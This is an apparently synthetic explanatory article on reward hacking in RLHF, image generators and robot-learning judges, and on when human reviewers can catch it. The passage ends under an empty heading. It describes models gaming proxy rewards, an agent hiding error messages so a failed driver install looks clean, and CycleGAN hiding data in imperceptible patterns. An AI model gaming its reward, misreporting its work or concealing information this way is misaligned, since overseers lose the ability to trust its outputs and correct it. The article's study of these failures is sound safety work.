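# How the legibility of images, robot motion, code and text affects whether people catch reward hacking

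## What is reward hacking, and what does it take for a person to catch it?

Reward hacking happens when an AI system scores well on its training signal without achieving what its designers wanted. Designers can rarely measure their real goal, so they choose a measurable substitute, called the proxy reward, and training pushes the system to increase it in any way that works. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists two older cases. In one, a boat in a video game kept circling and hitting the same target because hits earned reward. In the other, a language model learned to write summaries that scored well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, but that people could barely read.

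Anyone who watches the boat for ten seconds, or reads one of the summaries, knows that something has gone wrong. People can look at other hacks and not notice them, in large part because the training signal in modern systems often comes from people.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, say reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that score higher on the proxy but worse on the true objective. Common usage is a little broader and also covers a model whose score rises while its real performance stays flat. They trace the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

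### Training on a reward

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat turns the heater on or off, and it earns a point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target. It chooses at random at first, but over many episodes it shifts towards the choices that earned points, until it has a sensible rule for when to heat, called a policy. With a language model, the policy is the model itself. It writes a whole response to a prompt, and that response receives a single score.

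For some tasks, a program can calculate the reward by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on code, but no program can tell whether a reply to a worried student was kind and useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) handles such tasks with a second model that imitates human judgement. Engineers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person prefers, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

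The usual reward model rests on one formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will pick A half the time. If A's score is two points higher, it predicts that they will pick A about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for whether a response is true. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

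A reward model learns from a limited set of examples, and its scores become unreliable for outputs unlike them. Engineers therefore usually add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the model it started from. The KL term is the average, over responses that the new model writes, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows large when the new model often writes things that the old one would almost never have written. The constant β sets the price of drifting. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, the reward model's score arrives once, at the end of the response,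 while the penalty applies to each token (a word or piece of a word) along the way.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a model can come to exploit a flawed reward despite a KL penalty. The model has three possible responses to a prompt. It gives the first two 49 per cent of the time each and the third 2 per cent of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the third triggers a spurious part of the reward and scores highest. The reward looks sound on the model's ordinary output because the better of the two common responses scores higher and the third rarely appears. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. The third response therefore becomes more likely than the best one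 once its lead in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of 49/2, which is about 3.2. With a lead of 0.1, that happens when β drops below roughly 0.03. Well below that value, the model mostly gives the third response, even though it is the least acceptable.

Lambert reports that many reasoning models are trained without the KL penalty, partly because they train for long stretches on problems with checkable answers, where the reward is less prone to over-optimization. This reward can still be exploited, because, as Wang and colleagues note, a program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a careful derivation and to a guess with fabricated reasoning.

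### The goal, the approval and the score

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards that are easy to confuse. The true goal, R*, is what developers want, such as a correct program. Measuring it usually takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. Human approval, R^human, is one person's judgment after a limited look. The training score, R^train, is an automatic stand-in for that approval, typically the output of a reward model.

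Part of the goal is lost when people judge answers, and more is lost when a reward model turns their approval into a score. People in a hurry overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that sound assertive, flatter them or run long. A reward model trained on their approval repeats these mistakes and adds errors of its own.

Suppose the language model happens to find one of those added errors, such as Lambert's example of a rare token whose repetition raises the score. The training score rises sharply, but a person who reads the output sees nonsense and rejects it, so little harm follows. A developer who spot-checks a few outputs will usually find this sort of hack.

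Now suppose the model learns to exploit a weakness the reward model picked up from the raters, such as a preference for confident, well-organised arguments. The training score and human approval both rise, but correctness doesn't change. Spot checks are much less useful here, because the developer doing them is also human and may be persuaded by the same arguments.

Fooling people should be harder than fooling the training score. During training the model gets feedback only from the score, not from the people whose approval the score imitates, so a hack learned from the score must also work on people to fool them. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces such hacks, using paid human evaluators. Many of the best-known examples of reward hacking, including the boat, fool only the training score, so they are poor evidence that people are good at spotting hacks in general.

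### How true quality peaks and falls

Overoptimization means pushing a proxy reward so far that true quality stops rising or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of it in language models. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and smaller proxy reward models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

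They measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the starting model and the optimised one, and they tried two methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, with no further training of the language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The fitted curves are:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

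R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. The constant α reflects how much real improvement early optimisation brings, and β reflects how quickly that improvement erodes as optimisation continues. (This β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty.) α and β both depend on the optimisation method, the size of the proxy model and the amount of data used to train it. Gao and colleagues link β mainly to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better.

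The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond the zero point, both formulas predict that the model performs worse than it did before optimisation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and so a gentler decline. In this setup, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not raise the peak, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

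These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are old by the field's standards, but the shape of the curve has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study how much additional preference data helps. The peak gain followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises that term by only about 40 per cent.

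The curves in these experiments track the gap between the training score and a fixed stand-in for human approval, with no person judging the outputs. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out the further error that arises when labellers choose options that only appear to match their intent, and they mention a robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. With real people as judges, approval could keep rising after performance on the true goal had begun to fall, and a developer watching the curve might never see it turn down.

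### What a catch requires

How far approval follows the true goal depends on how well people can judge the output. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call reasoning legible when it is clear and easy to check, and they measure this as the accuracy of people who judge solutions under a time limit. (In robotics the same word has another meaning, namely how easily an observer can read a robot's intent from its movements.)

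A useful measure of how well people catch reward hacking is the catch rate, the share of wrong or hacked outputs that evaluators reject at a given time budget and level of expertise. It equals one minus the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that they approve. If reviewers with ten minutes per program approve 30 of 100 faulty programs, their catch rate is 70 per cent. Interpreting the catch rate also requires knowing how often the same reviewers accept correct work, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100 per cent. Kirchner and colleagues include both in their definition, which says that a judge should accept correct solutions and not be fooled by incorrect ones written to deceive.

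How often people catch reward hacking depends on the output, how it is shown, who judges it and how long they have, so a general claim that code is illegible is incomplete. A program is more legible to a reviewer who can run it than to one who has only a printout, and more legible to a specialist than to a beginner. Training can also change legibility. Kirchner and colleagues found that optimising solutions to school maths problems only for correct answers made them harder for people to check.

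Three things have to go right for a person to catch a hack. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that can be adapted to show each of them failing. An AI agent installs graphics drivers, and the user judges its work from the log on the screen.

- **The flaw has to leave a trace in what the person sees.** The agent can send error messages to a location that discards them. A user who takes a clean log as good news will then prefer the run that hid its failure, and training will reinforce the hiding. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. When people see only part of what happened, standard RLHF favours whatever looks best to them, and under stated conditions the resulting model overstates its performance, wastes effort on making a good impression, or does both. More time with the log does not help, though a suspicious user might ask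 for another view of the machine.
- **The person has to notice the trace in time.** Let the agent leave the error message in, on line 3,000 of a very long log. The evidence is now in full view, and a user with two minutes will probably miss it.
- **The person has to know what a correct output would be.** A user may read that line and be unable to tell a failure from a harmless warning. Someone who has installed drivers a hundred times can tell at once, and would probably have found the line sooner too.

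If we ignore lucky guesses and people who suspect everything, the catch rate is the product of these probabilities, each conditional on the previous step succeeding. If half of all hacks leave no trace, even a perfect reader catches only half.

The conditions suggest that images and motion are easier to judge than other kinds of output, or modalities, such as code, arguments and long texts. The flaw in a distorted face or a falling robot is visible, and everybody knows what a face or a walk should look like. A bug may appear only on inputs that nobody tries. Finding the false step in an argument takes slow reading and some knowledge of the subject, and checking a long report can mean going back to its sources. The familiar examples fit this contrast, but they are an unbalanced sample. The boat exploited a crude game score that was not designed to imitate human approval, whereas the most worrying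 text cases exploit reward models built from that approval. A fair test has to compare hacks of the same sort, using judges with similar time and skill.

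## Which reward hacks can people see in images, and which do they miss?

People catch a reward hack in an image most easily when it visibly ruins the picture. Some of the clearest cases come from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023). A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. Black and colleagues treated each step as an action, scored only the finished picture, and trained the image generator Stable Diffusion to raise the score.

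One reward in "Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" was the size of the image file after JPEG compression, with larger files scoring higher. The paper uses file size because captions rarely mention it, so nobody can ask for it in a prompt. All the pictures were 512 by 512 pixels, so file size depended only on how hard the content was to compress. A smooth sky takes up few bytes because neighbouring pixels are nearly the same, while random speckle takes up many because no pixel helps to predict the next. The prompts asked for animals, and at first the generator drew animals with sharp edges and fine noise. With more training, the animals disappeared and only noise was left. The reward didn't depend on whether the picture showed an animal, so losing the animal didn't lower the score.

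Another reward was supposed to measure whether the picture matched the prompt. LLaVA, a model that takes in images and produces text, described each picture, and a second program measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture. One result has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA's descriptions relied on the lettering, a weakness that typographic attacks exploit, and garbled lettering was evidently easier to produce than the right number of turtles.

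Both hacks raise the training score without producing images that people approve of, so a developer who looks at a few samples will find them. The square of noise is easier to catch because anyone can reject it without knowing the prompt. To reject the turtles, a viewer has to know that the prompt asked for six and then count them, although the misspelt caption happens to reveal that something is wrong. Some people in a hurry would probably accept an image of eight turtles under a neat sign reading "six turtles".

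Other changes in the same experiments are harder to classify as reward hacks. When the reward was an aesthetic score learned from 176,000 human ratings, the generator switched from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. The highest-rated images in the ratings data were mostly artwork, so the score reflected its training data. A user who typed "wolf" and wanted a photograph would be disappointed, even though nothing is wrong with the drawing. In the prompt-matching runs, nearly all the pictures drifted towards cartoons, which nobody had asked for. Black and colleagues suggest that this happened either because pictures of animals washing dishes are mostly cartoons in the original training data or because LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, the drift is a mild reward hack, even though the pictures look good.

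### Distorted objects under every reward

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that developers actually use, rather than an artificial goal like file size. They trained Janus-Pro, an openly available image generator, for about 3,000 steps against one reward at a time. The first reward, HPS, is a model trained to predict which of several images people prefer. The second, Grounding DINO, is an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt appear in the picture. The third, which they call ORM, is a language model with vision, trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. They also trained Janus-Pro against HPS and Grounding DINO together.

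Training on HPS first produced striking colours and vivid backgrounds, then over-saturated pictures in which objects lost their shape and position. Prompt-matching scores fell as the preference score rose, and the measurements began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced plain scenes with one central object, which are easy to detect and match to a prompt. These pictures followed the prompt better but were less varied and realistic, and their preference and aesthetic scores fell. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made training steadier, but the pictures still looked saturated and unrealistic.

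All four set-ups also produced broken objects. Hong and colleagues show tennis rackets with impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why no reward had prevented this, they collected 202 human-labelled pairs of images, each with one clean and one flawed image for the same prompt. A reward got 1 if it rated the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it rated the flawed image higher, so choosing at random would average about 0.5.

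| Reward | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Flawed image higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| DeQA | 0.51 | 104 | 98 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| MANIQA | 0.39 | 80 | 122 | 0 |

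With 202 pairs, chance alone moves such a score by about 0.035 in either direction, so HPS and DeQA are indistinguishable from random guessing. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA (a model that rates image quality) did worse than guessing by more than chance easily explains, so training on either could push a generator towards broken objects. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score. For example, once Grounding DINO has detected a tennis racket, a bent frame doesn't change its score.

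ArtifactReward, in the top row, is the repair that Hong and colleagues built. It uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with its weights unchanged, and asks it whether the picture contains unrealistic flaws. The score is

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. Only the wording of the question was trained. Starting from a one-line question, an automatic procedure collected the images that the model had misjudged, had a model reflect on the mistakes and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. About 200 example images were enough. The final question names irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles. Hong and colleagues do not state whether the 200 examples were separate from the 202 test pairs, so 0.80 may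 be somewhat generous.

They then added ArtifactReward to each training run. The table gives realism scores on WISE, a set of test prompts, for the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the scoring.

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
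| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Realism improved in every row. The aesthetic score usually fell, as expected when colours become less vivid; for the small HPS model it dropped from 0.61 to 0.55. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports that a different automatic judge also rated the repaired models higher. Its faithfulness score for the small HPS model rose from 0.76 to 0.93.

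The results without ArtifactReward fit less well with the claim that the original rewards made pictures worse. On the small model, every reward raised realism above the starting point, even though the pictures contained broken objects. On the larger model, HPS clearly lowered realism and Grounding DINO lowered it slightly, while ORM raised it. Hong and colleagues also tracked the ArtifactReward score during ordinary training and found no meaningful increase under any of the existing rewards. These results are better evidence that the rewards failed to remove broken objects than that they caused them. The over-saturated colours are a clearer case of a hack, because the preference score rose as they appeared.

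The 202 pairs don't measure how often people catch reward hacks either. People supplied the labels, so the rewards are judged against human judgement, and the set includes only flaws that people noticed. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing people. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2 by several methods against ImageReward, a model of human preferences. Raters then compared pictures made from the same prompt and the same starting noise, for 400 prompts, with five raters per comparison. A method called ReFL reached the highest ImageReward score on one set of prompts, 1.29, against 0.85 for the researchers' own method and 0.17 for the untrained model. Despite ReFL's higher score, the raters put it fourth of the five methods and the researchers' method first. ReFL's pictures were over-detailed and speckled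 with fine noise. The raters had a rival picture beside each one, which makes the job easier than judging a single image, and the researchers had an interest in the result.

### Why a reward can miss what people notice

Many image rewards use an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a much shorter list of numbers. The reward depends only on that list, so two pictures with the same list get the same reward, however different they look.

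Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, put this in mathematical form. Write f(x) for the encoder's output on picture x, and add a small change d. Then

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J·d

where J is the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output number responds to each pixel value. If J·d is zero, the change has no effect on the reward to a first approximation. The set of all such changes is the null space of J, and it is enormous. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. An encoder that reduces them to 1,000 leaves at least 785,432 independent directions in which a slight change to the picture doesn't register. Adding a second encoder helps, because a change now has to escape both, but four encoders of that size would still leave more than 782,000.

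Most of those directions are harmless, and a reward should ignore some of them, such as a slightly different pattern of leaves on a tree. Problems start late in training, when the generator has gained most of the reward available from changes that the encoder registers. Further training can then move the image in directions that carry no penalty, while the score rises slightly or stays the same. If people are sensitive to one of those directions, the image ends up with a visible flaw and a high score.

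Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained a fast image generator, which makes a picture in 5 steps, to imitate a slow one that takes 50. The reward was the similarity between encoded versions of the two generators' pictures. They had planned to train for 20 epochs (rounds of training). When they continued to 50, quality held for a few more epochs and then declined, and by epoch 35 the pictures had regular patterns of visible artefacts that the reward did not penalise. They also tried comparing the pictures pixel by pixel, which leaves far fewer changes unpenalised. That reward took longer to exploit, but the generator learned slowly and made worse pictures within the same budget, because the reward also penalised differences that nobody cares about.

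Some hacks can't be explained by the null space, because the score responds to something visible but gives it the wrong value. The lettering above the turtles changed LLaVA's description a great deal, and the reward rose because the description was wrong. Over-saturated colours also strongly affected HPS scores. The two kinds of problem need different repairs. A reward that misses bent rackets needs a new source of information, whereas one that overvalues colour already has the information and needs better examples.

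### Deciding when to stop

In all these experiments, the training score is useless for deciding when to stop, because it keeps rising or stays high while the images get worse. Black and colleagues looked through saved versions of each model and picked the last one from before the model began to deteriorate. Research from 2025 and 2026 still relies on looking at the images, or on a second measure not used in training.

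Tighkhorshid and colleagues used FID, which compares the statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of real ones. They computed it on prompts kept out of training and used it once to set the length of each kind of run. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, trained an image generator against their own reward model and tracked PickScore, a separate model of human preferences. Both scores rose at first, but in longer runs PickScore levelled off or fell, and the reason was visible in the pictures. By step 780 the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts hadn't asked for any, and drifting towards an anime style whenever the prompt didn't specify a realistic one.

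A held-out score helps only when its mistakes differ from those of the training reward. PickScore agrees with people about which of two pictures is better in only 63 to 79 per cent of cases across the four benchmarks that Liu and colleagues report. It can also be hacked. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, trained the generator FLUX.1-dev directly on PickScore and raised the score from 22.06 to 24.25. They concede that a higher score does not necessarily mean a better picture, and that the optimised pictures often contain too much detail, which they regard as reward hacking. A developer who used PickScore to check another reward could easily mistake that excess detail for progress. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, Aesthetic Score would have failed as a check on HPS training, because both scores rose while the colours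 became unreal.

Wang and Yu suggest looking at the pictures and striking a balance. They left the KL penalty out of most of their runs because it slowed training, while Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty and similar restraints delayed hacking. Looking is a reasonable check for this kind of damage, because a person can inspect a grid of sample pictures in seconds and notice excess texture or a bear-headed man without special training. Inspection works less well on the anime drift, because a single anime picture of a castle may be exactly what the user wanted.

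### What one picture cannot show

Raters who see one image at a time can miss a lack of diversity. If a generator returns nearly the same convincing portrait of a judge to every user, each rater correctly approves the portrait they see, because the fault is only visible across the whole set. Zhang and colleagues make this point, and their figures give some indication of how far the problem can go unnoticed.

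They sorted generated people into four skin-tone groups and measured how far the shares were from an even split:

√[(s₁ − ¼)² + (s₂ − ¼)² + (s₃ − ¼)² + (s₄ − ¼)²]

where s₁ to s₄ are the shares of the four groups. An even split scores 0, and a set in which everyone belongs to one group scores about 0.87. Training on ImageReward alone raised the generator's preference score from 0.27 to 0.78. Over the same training the skin-tone measure worsened from 0.567 to 0.659. If the three smaller groups were equal in size, that would correspond to the largest group growing from about 74 to 82 per cent of the people shown. To detect a shift of that size reliably, someone would need to tally roughly 400 portraits from each version of the model. Nobody doing spot checks looks at that many, and a rater who compares two pictures at a time never makes the tally at all.

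The fix also had to score images in sets, so Zhang and colleagues generated 16 images for each prompt, ran a skin-tone classifier over them and rewarded the set for an even spread of skin tones. Training on this diversity reward alone improved the skin-tone measure to 0.479 but lowered the preference score to 0.09, below the untrained model's score. Training on preference, diversity and object placement together recovered most of the improvement in both, with 0.499 for skin tone and 0.70 for preference.

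In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the rewards themselves. They kept the generator's weights fixed and adjusted only the random noise from which each picture starts, moving it step by step towards a higher reward, so that each picture could be compared before and after. With prompts that specified no race or gender, such as a doctor working at a hospital, optimising for HPS or ImageReward turned more than 80 per cent of the Black subjects into people whom a classifier labelled White. Optimising for ImageReward also changed the label from female to male in more than 39 per cent of the images that started as female.

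Optimising for PickScore mainly sexualised the subjects. When prompts named a subject's race and gender and an innocuous activity, such as holding a mobile phone, optimisation raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe. The rise averaged 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. Abdel Magid and colleagues show subjects losing clothes and taking up sexualised poses. A person who sees one of these pictures next to its prompt can tell that something has gone wrong, but has to count flagged pictures to find the difference between men and women. Noticing the change of race requires the earlier picture, because each new doctor looks plausible alone.

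These are reward hacks if the designers wanted neutral treatment of a neutral prompt, a fair assumption for a general-purpose generator. The score goes up, but picture quality has no reason to depend on the doctor's race. They are also the more troublesome kind of hack, because part of the error may come from people. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown, and found that HPS and ImageReward, both trained on human preferences, generally ranked White subjects highest. If the original raters unknowingly leaned the same way, asking more raters which picture they like would only confirm the score. Biased training pictures or prompts could produce the same pattern, and the experiments don't show how much each source contributes.

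### Hidden signals and plausible detail

Some hacks are invisible to people no matter how many images they look at. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) gives the standard example. CycleGAN trains a pair of networks to translate between two kinds of image, here aerial photographs and street maps. One network turns a photograph into a map, and the other turns the map back into a photograph. Training rewards the pair for making maps that look real and for recovering the original photograph.

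Chu and colleagues studied a network that had to turn aerial photographs into realistic street maps and a second network that had to rebuild the photographs from those maps. These demands conflict because street maps leave out details such as roof vents, yet the rebuilt photographs still showed them. They found that the first network was storing the missing detail in the map as a faint, high-frequency pattern that people could hardly see, and the second network was decoding it. They confirmed this by adding their own pattern to a map. The map looked unchanged, but the second network turned it into an aerial photograph they had chosen in advance.

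This is a reward hack because the designers wanted the networks to learn how maps and photographs correspond, and the networks instead hid the photograph's details in the map. A human reviewer who saw only the maps would almost never have caught this, however long they looked. A reviewer who compared a map with its returned photograph would have had a fair chance, because the photograph contained details that nobody could have worked out from the map.

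Medical imaging has a related problem, where the false detail is visible but looks right. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained networks, including CycleGAN, to convert one type of brain scan into another. The training partly rewarded output that looked like a typical scan of the second type. The networks removed tumours from patients' scans when the examples of that type contained none, and added tumours to healthy patients' scans when the examples all showed them. The output could look like an ordinary scan, so a doctor without the original would have little reason to suspect an error. This fits the definition of reward hacking well, because the networks matched the look of the examples at the expense of the real goal, which was to preserve the patient's anatomy.

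Other false details in scans are closer to ordinary error. To shorten an MRI examination, a scanner can collect a fraction of the usual measurements and a network can fill in the rest. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to do this for brain scans, in which radiologists assessed the best entries. Some reconstructions contained structures that weren't in the patient, including a false blood vessel. The networks had trained on complete scans, but a false vessel occupies few pixels and so only slightly lowers a reconstruction's similarity to the real image. That leaves some gap between the score and the goal. The main cause of these errors is missing data, though, and the term "reward hack" would lose its meaning if it covered every wrong guess.

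People also often fail to tell realistic generated images from real ones. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca and colleagues (2025) analysed an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people judged whether pictures were real or generated. The players were right in 62 per cent of about 287,000 judgements, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. They did best with portraits of people and worse with landscapes. In a second large experiment, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy depended on the complexity of the scene, the kinds of flaw present, how long people could look and whether a person had selected the generated images beforehand. The generators in both experiments are now out of date, and newer ones are unlikely to have made the task easier.

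Failing this quiz doesn't mean that people are missing reward hacks. The players were trying to work out where a picture came from, and a good enough picture contains no evidence about that. A generator that was asked for a photograph of a harbour and produced one that passes for real has done what was asked. The results are still relevant to reward hacking because people are good at noticing extra limbs and melted rackets, and as generators stop making those errors, the absence of obvious flaws becomes weaker evidence that a picture is accurate.

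## Can people tell from a video whether a robot did the task?

People can usually tell from a video whether a robot did the task, as long as the camera shows the part of the scene where the task succeeds or fails. The standard example is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Anyone who knows that the game is a race can see the problem in the video.

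### A backflip is easy to judge and hard to specify

Human judgement can also replace a written reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots using people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. People took three to five seconds to pick the better clip, call the two equal or say they couldn't compare them. The robots trained on a reward model fitted to these choices, as in RLHF for language models.

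A person taught a simulated robot to do backflips by making about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, so the person saw only a small sample of what it did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, compares this with a reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand. The formula multiplied backward rotation by a mixture of height and other quantities, and produced a much less elegant backflip.

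People can easily tell from a video whether a robot did a backflip, because its whole body is in view, the movement is brief, and everybody knows what a backflip looks like. Other tasks can be harder to judge from video. Christiano and colleagues also trained agents to play Atari games, and on Qbert the agent that learned from human feedback never got past the first level. They suggest that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. They allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, but they did not measure the real error rate.

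### Mistakes that a viewer would catch

Even an hour per task is a lot of human attention, so robotics researchers increasingly use vision-language models as judges. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 of them. Each model read an instruction, watched a video of a robot, and scored the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Over 2,831 videos, GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, was off by 0.91. The researchers' own model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67.

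These averages include some errors that Lee and colleagues call "easy for humans to catch". In one video the robot should pull out a drawer, but the gripper misses the handle and drops to one side. The drawer stays shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opens the drawer, and the model gave it 2. When the researchers asked the model to describe the failed attempt in detail, it correctly listed the box, the handle and the tins in the background, but it also described the gripper closing on the handle and pulling, which never happened.

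Lee and colleagues' third example is less clear. The robot had to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel, and the video ends with the monkey held above the towel. Gemini Robotics-ER scored this as a perfect placement. The paper calls the hovering obvious in one passage and the final frame ambiguous in another. A single camera may not show whether a toy is touching a towel or just above it, and people have trouble telling too.

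Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with different judges supplying the reward:

| Source of the reward | Monkey placed on towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between the person and RoboReward 8B could be partly luck, but the gap between the person and Gemini Robotics-ER is too large to be explained by luck. The comparison is imperfect because the person marked each attempt as a success or failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. Still, a person watching the attempts provided a good enough reward to teach both tasks.

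The set of 2,831 videos can't show how accurate people are, because it contains only videos whose scores a human accepted. One annotator checked each proposed score, with an explanation from GPT-5 mini on the screen, and the researchers discarded every video whose score the annotator rejected.

A robot in training will repeat whatever earns a high score, so scoring errors can do more harm than occasional random mistakes would. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 tasks. The robots began with random movements and got their reward only from a vision-language model. For each task, the researchers compared perceived success, the highest progress the reward model predicted, with true success, the highest progress the robot actually made. When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro supplied the reward, many failed tasks had high perceived success but almost no true success, because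 the robots had learned to produce scenes that the models misjudged.

Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand to find out what went wrong. In 42 per cent of failures with GPT-5 and 38 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro, the main fault was that the model detected a success that hadn't happened. The models mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper close to an object for a grasp. The figure was 9 per cent for SOLE-R1, which the researchers built specifically as a reward model. When SOLE-R1 failed, its scores were more often low, so the robot learned little, but the scores would not have misled a developer. Training on unsuccessful attempts made SOLE-R1 harder to exploit than a version trained only on expert demonstrations and reversed clips of them.

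The researchers reviewed these attempts themselves, and they knew the tasks well and had no reason to hurry. Their review is good evidence that the errors are visible on video, but a paid rater with five seconds per clip might catch fewer.

### When the camera hides the failure

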